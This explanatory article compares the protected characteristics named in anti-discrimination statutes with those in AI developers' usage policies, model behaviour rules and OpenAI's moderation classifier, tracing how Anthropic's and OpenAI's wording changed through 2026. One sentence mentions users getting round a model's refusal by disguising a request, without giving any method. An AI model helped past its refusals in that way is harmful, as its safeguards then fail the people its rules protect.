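# Protected characteristics in AI developers' content policies, compared with anti-discrimination law and with internal rules

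## What a protected characteristic is in law and in an AI content policy

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, religion or disability, on the basis of which a law or company policy forbids certain treatment or speech. The term comes from anti-discrimination law, which forbids an employer to refuse someone a job, or a landlord to refuse someone a flat, because of such a trait. Companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have borrowed the idea for their rules on what people may do with a model and what the model may produce, though some use the term "protected attribute". Their lists resemble the statutory ones but mostly regulate different things, so one needs to know what each list is for to interpret a difference between a company's list and a statute.

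Suppose a landlord pastes forty rental applications into a chatbot and asks it to drop every applicant who seems to be Muslim. The chatbot returns a shortlist and polite rejection letters that contain nothing offensive. But several people have lost the chance of a home because of their religion, which the US Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes unlawful for most landlords. Suppose another user asks the same chatbot for an essay expressing contempt for Islam and Muslims. Nobody loses a home, a job or a loan, and the user may never show the essay to anyone. No US statute forbids it, and one that did would very probably violate the First Amendment, but the developer may still decide that its model should refuse to write it.

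A discrimination rule forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic in decisions such as hiring, lending or renting out property, while a hate rule forbids speech that attacks people because of such a characteristic. Many developers put both rules in one document, sometimes in one sentence, which is a large part of why their lists of protected characteristics are hard to compare with the law.

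The two also differ in how a breach can be detected. A moderation classifier (a model that labels text by category of harm) can flag the essay from its words alone, but not the shortlist. To catch the landlord, someone has to know what the output is for and often has to compare many decisions, because a more careful landlord would ask for a ranking by surname or neighbourhood without mentioning religion. Anti-discrimination law can apply to that conduct too, since in many settings it covers unjustified unequal effects as well as deliberate exclusion.

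Speech can itself be unlawful discrimination. The Fair Housing Act bans rental advertisements that state a religious preference, so a chatbot-written listing that turns Muslims away is unlawful. Slurs directed at a colleague can amount to harassment under employment law. In both cases, though, the words are part of a transaction or relationship that the law already regulates, unlike a freestanding essay.

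### Whom anti-discrimination law binds

Most anti-discrimination law applies to people who hold something others need: employers, landlords, lenders, and businesses that serve the public. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful for an employer "to fail or refuse to hire or to discharge any individual" on a listed ground. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law, gives the five grounds as race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The University of Oregon's *CRA 1964 Title VII* (2021) recounts that women's organisations disagreed over including sex, because a ban on sex classifications might undermine labour laws passed for women's benefit.

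Title II of the same statute, the U.S. Congress' *Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), applies to places of public accommodation, such as hotels and restaurants. It entitles everyone to "full and equal enjoyment" of the goods and services these places offer, without discrimination based on race, color, religion or national origin. Title II does not list sex, so the act protects different characteristics depending on whether the defendant is an employer or a place of public accommodation.

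British law uses a single list of nine protected characteristics, set out in section 4 of the Equality Act. Other parts of the act apply the list to work, housing, services and public functions, with some exceptions. *Protected characteristics*, guidance from Britain's workplace conciliation service, Acas, says that an employer must not discriminate against a worker because of any of the nine.

These laws mostly protect a characteristic, not a particular group. "Race" in Title VII covers a white applicant as fully as a Black one. The exceptions are in the two federal statutes that supplement Title VII. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects only people aged 40 and over, and under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, a person without a disability cannot bring a claim against an employer for favouring someone who has one.

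### Closed and open lists

A closed list protects only the characteristics it names, while an open list gives examples and leaves room for others, usually with a phrase like "such as" or "or any other trait". The table sets out the main legal lists. Two are from constitutional texts, Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 15 of India's constitution. The last is from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, which legislators wrote specifically for AI systems.

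| Law | Characteristics | Closed or open | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Title VII, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Closed | Employers with 15 or more employees, unions, employment agencies |
| US: Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 | Age, from 40 upwards | Closed | Employers with 20 or more employees, unions, employment agencies |
| US: Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 | Disability | Closed | Employers with 15 or more employees, state and local government, businesses open to the public |
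| UK: *Equality Act 2010*, section 4 | Race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, marriage and civil partnership | Closed | Employers, landlords, service providers, public bodies |
| EU: Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | Sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or any other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age, sexual orientation; separately, nationality within the scope of the EU treaties | Open ("any ground such as") | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law; in some fields private parties too, under the EU court's case law |
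| India: Constitution, Article 15 | Religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth | Closed | The state; for access to shops, restaurants, hotels and similar places, private persons too |
| Colorado: 2024 AI Act (never in force) | Actual or perceived age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status | Open, but only to other classifications that state or federal law protects | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems |

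Only race, religion and sex appear on every list, apart from the two US statutes that each cover a single trait. Caste appears by name only on India's list, and political opinion only on the EU's. No list names immigration status, meaning a person's legal position in a country rather than where they or their ancestors came from.

Colorado's list falls between the two types. It did not name sexual orientation, for example, but would have covered it, because the new act included every classification protected by other laws and Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act protects sexual orientation. The list would not have covered an unlisted trait that no other law protected. Article 21 of the Charter has no such limit, so a court can in principle recognise a ground that no legislature has listed.

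Courts can also expand a closed list without anyone amending it, by interpreting the words already on it broadly. Title VII has never named sexual orientation, but in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. India's Supreme Court interpreted "sex" in Article 15 similarly in *Navtej Singh Johar* (2018).

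Whether a developer's list is open or closed also affects how much one can infer from a missing trait. If the list is closed, the trait is unprotected unless a listed term can be read to include it. If the list is open, the trait may still be protected, so it matters who decides whether it qualifies. Under a statute, a judge decides and gives reasons in public, while under a company policy, an employee, a contractor or the model itself decides, and the company seldom publishes the reasoning. An open list in a usage policy may well protect more people than a closed one, but customers and members of unlisted groups are less able to predict the result.

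### Four kinds of company document

Developers and social networks list protected characteristics in at least four kinds of document, and the same words have different consequences in each.

The usage policy is the developer's public set of rules for customers and users. The developer's policy and legal staff write it, and customers accept it along with the terms of service, so it binds them by contract. If a customer breaches it, the developer can issue a warning or restrict or close the account. The rejected tenant in the example is not a party to that contract and generally cannot enforce it. If the developer misses the landlord's breach or ignores it, the tenant's remedy lies in housing law.

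Behaviour rules describe how the model should act. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Each company writes its document for training and evaluating its models, and publishes it so that outsiders know what to expect. A user cannot breach these rules, though a request may breach the company's usage policy. If the model writes an essay that it should decline under the rules, the company has a defect to fix, probably by further training.

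Social networks' platform rules govern what account holders post, and the usual sanctions are removal of the post and limits on the account. Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the most relevant here because Meta also develops AI models. The scornful essay falls under these rules only once its author posts it.

Internal standards are unpublished guidelines for the staff and contractors who judge model outputs during training and testing. A contractor who does not follow them has work sent back or loses the assignment. These standards can shape a model more directly than anything the company publishes, because the outputs that raters accept become examples for the model to imitate. Outsiders usually learn of them only through leaks and press reports, so they normally cannot tell whether an internal standard is stricter or looser than the public rule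 on the same subject. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a US company's public description of its rules as a deceptive practice if it were materially false. Otherwise, companies have no general legal duty to make their internal standards match their public rules.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried to write a list of protected characteristics into AI law. The 2024 act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers (businesses that use a system, such as a landlord who screens tenants with a chatbot) would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact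 on the basis of the traits in the table. Using a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, or to redress historical discrimination, did not count as algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year.

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Legislators later moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general to block enforcement. It argued that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives.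 The US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, alleging that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no list of protected characteristics. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), applies the state's existing anti-discrimination laws to automated decisions. Its new requirements are mostly procedural. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated decision-making technology in a consequential decision. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the decision within 30 days. On request, it must also offer a way to correct wrong personal data and,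 to the extent commercially reasonable, a human review.

In early December 2026, the 2024 act was gone, and its successor had become law but would not take effect until 1 January 2027. Colorado adopted the implementing rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), but a federal court order restricts enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to seek an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) interprets the order as covering violations that occur during the waiting period, which would mean the attorney general could not pursue them later. The order does not stop private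 claims under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

Both versions also give legal effect to developers' usage policies. The 2024 act took chatbots off the high-risk list if their policy banned "discriminatory or harmful" content. That exemption had little effect, because it lapsed as soon as the chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 act exempts a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and if its policy bars using the output in them. In the terms used above, the condition has changed from something close to a hate rule, about what the model produces, to a rule about decisions people make with its output.

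### What a developer can and cannot decide for itself

A developer has nearly free choice over what its hate rule covers. No general US law requires a company to have such a rule, so no statute sets a minimum list of protected characteristics. A developer can add caste or veteran status, drop either later, or protect a religion's followers while allowing any abuse of its doctrines. Some other countries set a minimum through criminal law. In England and Wales it is an offence to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexual orientation, although the religious offence requires threatening words and leaves room for insult and ridicule. These offences cover little speech, and a typical developer's hate rule goes well beyond them. How far it goes depends on product design, reputation and the company's view of free expression.

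A developer's policy can forbid more than discrimination law does, for instance by banning use of its model to screen out tenants by political opinion where the law allows this. But the policy cannot lower the legal minimum. If it failed to mention religion, a landlord who used the model to screen out tenants by religion would still be breaking the Fair Housing Act, because the duty comes from the statute and is owed to the applicants, who never agreed to the policy. Britain's Equality Act expressly provides, in section 144, that a party cannot enforce a contract term in its favour that would exclude or limit the act.

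The company that supplied the software may also be liable, along with the landlord. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in 2023 that Fair Housing Act claims could proceed against a firm that scored rental applicants, even though landlords made the final decisions. The firm settled the following year.

Colorado's new act sets out how developers and deployers share liability under state anti-discrimination law. Both can be liable, in proportion to their fault, for a decision that the technology materially influenced. A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. Contract terms that shield either side from the consequences of its own discrimination are void, with one exception. A developer that met its disclosure duties can keep such protection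 if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended or contracted for. This exception depends on limits on use, the kind of restriction that a usage policy contains.

A policy that forbids tenant screening can therefore help settle whether the developer or the landlord pays, but it does not weaken the applicant's claim against the landlord. The act also provides that using automated technology is no defence to liability for discrimination, so the landlord could not avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot chose the names.

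## Anthropic's list and how its wording changed by November 2026

Anthropic has changed its public list of protected characteristics at least twice since 2023. The list is part of one bullet point in the company's usage policy, which applies to individuals, businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. The latest wording, which took effect on 12 November 2026, includes caste and disability for the first time and drops a closing phrase that had extended the rule to "any other identifying trait".

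Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, forbade users to encourage hate speech or discriminatory practices that could harm people because of their protected attributes, and gave six examples of these attributes: race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender and sexual orientation. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, kept the six examples and the closing phrase but applied them to a ban on promoting "discriminatory practices or behaviors". The clause no longer mentioned hate speech or required that the conduct could cause harm. The policy moved hate to a separate bullet on violent extremism, terrorism and "hateful behavior", which named no traits.

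Anthropic has kept that split, so only its discrimination rule lists protected characteristics. A request for an essay expressing contempt for Muslims fits best under the hate rule, but the policy does not define "hateful behavior". Adding caste in 2026 formally changed only the discrimination rule, though staff who apply the policy probably read the neighbouring bullets together.

Anthropic replaced "nationality" with "national origin" in the next version, effective 15 September 2025. *Prohibition on Incitement of Violence and Hateful Behavior*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause as it stood on 6 March 2026. The list includes "national origin", and the rest of the 2024 wording is unchanged. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* identifies the text captured that day as the September 2025 version.

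The remaining changes appear in the current text, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. That page showed no effective date in late November 2026, but ConductAtlas recorded that the version it captured in October was dated 12 November. Anthropic gave the same date in its announcement, which Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes. ConductAtlas flagged only the October change to the policy as important, so that change very probably added caste and disability.

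| In effect from | Conduct the clause forbids | Traits named | How the list opens and closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Encouraging hate speech or potentially harmful discriminatory practices | Race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation | "such as"; "or any other identifying trait" |
| 6 June 2024 | Promoting discriminatory practices or behaviours | The same six | Unchanged |
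| 15 September 2025 | Unchanged | National origin replaces nationality | Unchanged |
| 12 November 2026 | Engaging in or promoting discriminatory practices or behaviours | Caste and disability added | "including"; no closing phrase |

Anthropic does not appear to have explained any of these edits in public. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) gives clarity as the aim and mentions changing laws as one factor, but does not discuss the list. *Usage policy update* (2025) summarises "some of the changes", on subjects such as cybersecurity and political content, but does not mention national origin.

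The known reasons for the 2026 revision are general. Anthropic cited its models' growing capabilities, new patterns of misuse and a need for clearer examples, according to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026). Teknófilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 October and describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing restrictions. If that is true of the list too, Anthropic may have thought that "any other identifying trait" already covered caste and disability. In that case, the edit made protection for those two traits explicit, but removing the phrase weakened the argument that the policy protects traits it still doesn't name.

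### What the new wording covers

"Promote" describes advocacy, such as a user asking Claude for a leaflet urging landlords to reject Muslims. "Engage in" plainly covers a landlord who has Claude drop Muslim applicants from a shortlist, but "promote" fits him less well because he is discriminating without trying to persuade anyone else to.

This gap was small for unlawful discrimination, because the 2023, 2024 and 2026 policies all separately ban illegal activity. The new verb matters more where discrimination is lawful. The US Fair Housing Act exempts some small buildings whose owner lives in them, so federal law may let the owner of a house with three flats turn away a Muslim applicant, provided the advertisement is neutral and state law does not forbid it. Using Claude to turn the applicant away now breaches Anthropic's policy.

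The phrase "one or more protected attributes", which dates from 2024, also covers combinations of attributes. The clause therefore covers a practice that disadvantages disabled women but not women in general or disabled men.

It is less clear whether the list is still open. "Including" normally introduces examples, and the US Supreme Court treated the word that way in *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941). Anthropic also introduces each group of prohibitions with "This includes". By grammar alone, then, the eight traits are examples of "protected attributes", but the policy does not define "protected", so it is unclear which other traits would count.

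If "protected" means protected by law, the clause resembles Colorado's abandoned 2024 list, which was open only to classifications that other statutes already covered, and the clause's scope would vary with the user's location. If it means protected by this policy, the definition is circular and the list is effectively closed. "Protected attributes" could also have a looser, everyday meaning, namely traits that people generally regard as improper grounds for worse treatment. Anthropic has not published which meaning it intends.

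Anthropic's help article *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which covers systems that carry out multi-step tasks, bars users from having agents build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". If the three terms have different meanings, some sensitive traits are not protected attributes. This supports a narrower reading of the usage policy, but only weakly, because the article is a set of illustrations and the terms may be near-synonyms.

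The old closing phrase avoided this problem by including its own test of whether a trait identifies someone. Read literally, that test would have covered an accent, a tattoo or a party badge. A lawyer might have limited it to traits that resemble the six examples, but someone refused a flat for being a refugee, for instance, could at least have cited the phrase.

Removing the phrase also made the earlier switch to "national origin" matter more. "Nationality" often means citizenship, while "national origin" means the country a person or their ancestors came from. A woman born in Chicago to Mexican parents has American nationality and Mexican national origin, so the new term better describes discrimination against her based on ancestry. It is less suited to cases where an employer rejects everyone without a French passport, whatever their ancestry. Under the 2025 text, citizenship could still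 count as another identifying trait, but since November 2026 the list has neither named citizenship nor included that closing phrase. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also use "national origin", to which courts have given a limited meaning, so Anthropic may have been aligning its list with US statutes.

### Age, gender identity, political views and immigration status

The current list leaves out several traits that anti-discrimination laws or other developers name. Their position under the policy differs.

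Age is not on the list, but it is still fairly well protected. An employer who uses Claude to reject a 55-year-old for being too old is usually breaking the law, and so breaches the policy's ban on violating "any other applicable laws or regulations". Age is also a protected attribute if "protected" means protected by statute.

"Gender" probably covers gender identity. The policy does not define that word either, but reading it to exclude transgender people would be strained, particularly after *Bostock*.

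It is unclear whether the policy covers political views. The EU's Charter lists political opinion, but no US federal statute stops a private landlord from rejecting a tenant over party membership, and only some state and local laws do. Where none applies, a landlord who does this breaches the policy only if "protected attributes" has the looser meaning. Anthropic's work on political even-handedness covers how Claude discusses politics, not how customers treat people because of their opinions.

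Immigration status has the weakest legal basis for protection, because none of the main anti-discrimination statutes lists it. A customer who wanted to exclude refugees from a service could argue that, under the 2026 wording, local law determines whether the exclusion is allowed.

In practice, this uncertainty mostly affects the customer. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to act if it learned that a user had violated the policy. The current text lets it warn, limit or cut off a user it only suspects of a violation. Anthropic's Safeguards Team, which enforces the policy, can therefore suspend an account without deciding what "protected" means. It has published no body of decisions from which a customer could work out the meaning.

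Some government customers may also have terms that differ from the public list. Anthropic reserves the right to "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with them if it judges the safeguards adequate. It has archived two texts of the policy dated 6 June 2024, which have identical trait lists, but only one includes the paragraph on government contracts. That paragraph neither singles out the discrimination clause nor exempts it, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has ever relaxed the clause for a government.

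### Other lists in the same policy

Anthropic names different traits elsewhere in the policy. One clause bans using its models to sort people by biometric data, such as images of their faces, in order to work out their race, politics, sexual orientation, sex life, beliefs about religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union. Another bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including on the basis of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", with predatory lending and pyramid schemes as examples.

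Both lists closely follow Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits a small set of AI practices. The European Parliament approved that law in March 2024, two months before Anthropic announced the revision that introduced the lists. This borrowing explains much of the mismatch. The biometric list covers facts that are dangerous to expose, so it includes union membership but omits gender, which is usually visible already. The exploitation list covers conditions that make a person easier to cheat.

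Disability was in Anthropic's policy for more than two years before it was added to the discrimination clause. Anthropic had recognised it as a vulnerability that fraudsters might exploit, but had not named it as a ground on which an employer might reject someone. Age is still listed as a vulnerability but not in the discrimination clause. Political opinion is in a similar position. A customer may not use Claude to guess a person's politics from a photograph, but it is unclear what rule applies to a customer who already knows the person's politics and acts on them.

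Anthropic relies mainly on procedural rules for decisions about individuals. Its 2023 policy banned businesses from making automated decisions about hiring, housing and creditworthiness. The 2024 policy allowed such uses if a qualified professional reviewed the decision and the business disclosed that it had used AI. Under the more detailed current version, a landlord may have Claude rank rental applications if a qualified person reviews the ranking, has the authority to change it and remains responsible for it, and if the applicants learn that AI played a part. Colorado's replacement act, by comparison, grants human review only on request and after an adverse outcome.

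Review by a qualified person is better at catching mistakes than prejudice. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field, plus a licence where the law requires one. An experienced landlord may well meet that definition, but if he asked for the Muslim applicants to be excluded, his own review will not reinstate them, so the discrimination clause is needed to prevent this.

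The policy mentions immigration only in a procedural requirement. The current text, unlike the 2024 version, requires qualified human review when Claude is used for decisions on immigration, asylum or citizenship status. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for decisions on status, so an official using Claude would need a human check even to grant asylum. The requirement protects people against careless rulings on their status, but not against a landlord or employer who treats them worse because of the status they already have.

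### The constitution and rules that defer to law

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out some protections for users that operators (businesses that build products on Claude) cannot override. One is that Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal action against users, including "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". The clause names no traits and does not need to, because legislatures and courts determine which traits the law protects.

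The clause protects the person who is talking to Claude. If a letting agency instructs its Claude chatbot to tell anyone with a Muslim-sounding name that the flat is taken, Claude should refuse, because the applicants are users. If a landlord pastes applications into the chat himself, he is the user, and the applicants are third parties whom the clause does not cover. Claude would have to base any refusal on the constitution's more general guidance on harm to others.

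Unlike a rule that names age, a rule that defers to law has different results in different places. Texas law, like the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, protects only workers aged 40 or over, so an employer there may reject a 30-year-old for being too young. In Britain, the Equality Act protects people of every age, and the employer would have to justify the decision. If employers in Houston and London both told a Claude-based recruiter to reject 30-year-olds as too young, the clause would probably require Claude to refuse only in London, and Claude may not know which city the applicant is in.

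A clause that defers to the law also stays current without redrafting. The Americans with Disabilities Act has protected disabled workers since 1990, yet Anthropic did not name disability in its discrimination clause until 2026. A clause that deferred to the law would have covered them from the start. It would also cover a new trait once a statute protected it, at least if the model had information about the statute, and would stop covering a trait if a legislature repealed the protection.

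The constitution's clause also includes the law's exceptions. In Britain, for example, a women's refuge may lawfully turn men away in some circumstances, and in those cases the clause gives Claude no reason to object. The usage policy lists gender and has no exceptions, so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether the refuge's rule is a "discriminatory practice".

A rule that defers to the law offers no protection where the law has none. It does not help a tenant whom a landlord lawfully rejects for their politics. It may not help a tenant rejected for their caste in most of the United States, where no statute expressly mentions caste and it is disputed whether existing categories such as race or ancestry cover it. It also cannot serve as a rule against hate speech in a country whose constitution protects most hateful speech. Anthropic's constitution partly fills that gap by separately instructing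 Claude to refuse to demean users in ways they would not want, even if an operator asks for it. This covers insults on any ground, but only when the target is the user. An essay of contempt for Muslims, written for a user who wants it, demeans no user and usually breaks no US law, so Claude has to judge the request by weighing free expression against harm and fairness.

Even where the law applies, Claude often lacks the facts to apply it. For example, unequal effects show up only across many applicants, and a rental chatbot normally deals with just one per conversation.

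## OpenAI's lists in its usage policies, Model Spec and moderation classifier

OpenAI has at least two public lists of protected characteristics, neither of them in its usage policies. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, names five characteristics and ends the list with "etc." The documentation for OpenAI's moderation classifier names eight, without an "etc." Both lists are part of rules about hate, whereas Anthropic's list is part of a rule about discrimination.

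| Document | Characteristics named | Closed or open | What the rule does | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies, in effect from 20 November 2026 | None | No list | Forbids harassment, threats and hate-based violence | Customers and users |
| Model Spec, October 2025 wording | Race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability | Open ("etc.") | Forbids hateful content that targets protected groups | OpenAI's models |
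| Moderation classifier, documentation of June 2026 | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste | Closed | Labels text as hate, but forbids nothing itself | Text that developers submit |

The classifier's eight traits match the eight that Anthropic's discrimination rule has listed since November 2026, except that OpenAI lists nationality and Anthropic lists national origin.

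### The usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using the company's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" or for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". The policies contain no other reference to hate and do not mention discrimination or protected characteristics.

A user who asks for an essay expressing contempt for Muslims therefore probably complies with the usage policies. The essay need not involve violence, and if the user never shows it to anyone, it does not harass anyone in the ordinary sense. However, OpenAI instructs its models to refuse such requests in the Model Spec. A user who gets round the refusal, for instance by disguising the request, does breach the usage policies, which forbid "circumventing our safeguards".

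The landlord who has a chatbot drop Muslim applicants more clearly violates the policies. They ban "illicit activities", which presumably include unlawful discrimination, and evaluating or classifying people based on their "personal traits", which fits sorting applicants by religion. Read literally, the second ban would also cover sorting job applicants by skill. But OpenAI probably had narrower practices in mind, because its examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, and the wording resembles the EU AI Act's prohibition of social scoring.

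OpenAI also requires human review of automated high-stakes actions in housing, employment, credit, migration and several other areas. A prejudiced landlord could satisfy this requirement, like Anthropic's similar one, by checking the shortlist of applicants himself.

OpenAI's policies give less protection than Anthropic's when the landlord's conduct is lawful. The owner of a small building exempt from the US Fair Housing Act could argue that turning away a Muslim applicant is not illicit. OpenAI would then have to rely on a broader clause, such as its ban on interfering with people's "exercise of human rights" or their access to critical services. International human rights treaties prohibit religious discrimination, so the clause could well apply, but the policy does not define how far it covers private decisions.

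An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policies dealt with discrimination directly. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into three lists in January 2024, one of them labelled "Universal". A copy of the policy on the website WiredWhite, from July 2024 or earlier, tells users not to repurpose or distribute output to harm others, for example to "discriminate based on protected attributes" or to promote hatred. OpenAI did not list the attributes, so "protected" was as ambiguous there as it is in Anthropic's present wording.

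The current text lacks the phrase, which OpenAI very probably removed in its October 2025 rewrite. The sections on harm to people in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October that year, already had the present wording on harassment and hate-based violence. The only other revision between the 2024 copy and that rewrite came in January 2025, and OpenAI describes it in its changelog as clarifying prohibitions under applicable laws. The most recent revision is also unlikely to have removed the phrase, since OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) lists changes on model training, minors, national security and resale of access, but none on hate or discrimination.

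OpenAI described the October 2025 rewrite as creating "a universal set of policies" for all its products. It does not appear to have explained why it dropped the reference to discrimination. Its lawyers may have considered the phrase redundant because the policy already bans illicit activity. That ban would cover most discrimination in hiring and housing, but not discrimination by landlords whom the law exempts.

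OpenAI also removed the list of traits from its rule on biometric data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure attacks on AI models, quotes the older rule, which forbade customers to categorise people from such data to infer attributes "such as their race, political opinions, religious beliefs, or sexual orientation". The current policy bans "inferring sensitive attributes" and gives no examples. The rule is probably broader now, since it could cover trade union membership or immigration status, but customers have to guess which attributes count as sensitive.

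Some traits still appear in narrower rules. On a help page about the EU AI Act, OpenAI tells customers not to exploit people's vulnerabilities based on age, disability or social situation, a rule that closely follows the act's wording. The usage policies forbid shaming minors for their body type or appearance. They have no equivalent clause for adults, although the general ban on harassment may cover the same conduct.

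### The Model Spec's open list

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models not to generate hateful content targeting protected groups ("race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc."). The ban covers slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanises. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the hate rule, though both updates included minor edits that OpenAI did not list.

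OpenAI's "etc." makes it certain that other groups are protected, while "including" in Anthropic's policy leaves this uncertain. But it doesn't give the model a test for identifying those groups. Caste and nationality are strong candidates because OpenAI lists them for its classifier, and age is a fairly strong one because many discrimination laws protect it. Political affiliation and immigration status are less clear, since only some laws protect political affiliation and hardly any name immigration status.

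OpenAI gives the rules in the Model Spec different levels of authority. The hate rule is at the highest level, called "root". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that neither a business that builds a product on the model nor a user can override a root rule. The rule against gratuitous abuse is at the "user" level, so the model should by default be civil about a user's colleague but may be rude if the user explicitly asks. Whether a group is protected can therefore determine whether the model will insult it on request.

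In OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor who asks the model to mock him should get jokes about his height and hairline, because OpenAI treats neither as a protected characteristic. A pupil who asks for new ways to taunt a gay schoolmate should get a refusal and an offer of jokes that put nobody down. The model should also refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, so the rule covers the majority religion in the United States as well as minority ones.

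As an exception to the rule, the model may quote or describe hateful material for critical or educational purposes without endorsing it. In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, along with an explanation of the harm. OpenAI accepts an answer that quotes an antisemitic leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains that the language treats people as vermin, but rejects one that reproduces such a slogan without criticism. A separate provision allows the model to translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user supplies, partly so that content moderators can use the model.

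Two more examples concern advertisements for a roommate in Brooklyn. In one, the user wants someone "fun and active" and adds "no white people". The model should write the advertisement but leave out the racial exclusion and explain why. In the other, the user adds "no parents", and the model should write the advertisement with that exclusion. OpenAI places the first under the hate rule and the second under the rule against abuse.

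The racial example extends the hate rule to discrimination. "No white people" contains no slur or insult, but OpenAI's stated reason for leaving it out is that it "would be discriminatory". The Model Spec may therefore give some of the protection that the usage policies no longer mention, at least when the discrimination is visible in the requested text.

The contrast with parents is hard to explain by housing law. The US Fair Housing Act protects families with children under 18, so a landlord who advertised a whole flat with "no parents" would probably be breaking it. But in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the act does not apply to choosing someone to share one's own home. That ruling does not bind courts in New York, where state and city laws also apply. By its reasoning, the act would not prohibit a roommate from excluding people by race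 either, although other civil rights laws might. OpenAI seems to have decided for itself to treat race, but not parenthood, as a protected characteristic.

A model that generalised from this example might write almost the same advertisement for a landlord with an empty flat, and so help him break the law. OpenAI separately tells its models not to facilitate illicit behaviour, which ought to prevent this, but only if the model recognises that he is looking for a tenant and not a roommate.

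Models also do not always follow their developers' published specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) generated prompts to test individual statements in these specifications and used AI models to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, it found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. That figure is not specific to the hate rule. The results also depend on the judges, and a judge from the same developer as the model it assesses may misread a rule in the same way.

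### How the classifier separates hate from harassment

OpenAI's public moderation classifier is a separate model that developers can use for free, within a rate limit. OpenAI released the model in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated 2 June 2026. A newspaper, for example, can send each reader's comment to the classifier and get back an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. The newspaper then decides whether to block the comment, send it to a human moderator or publish it.

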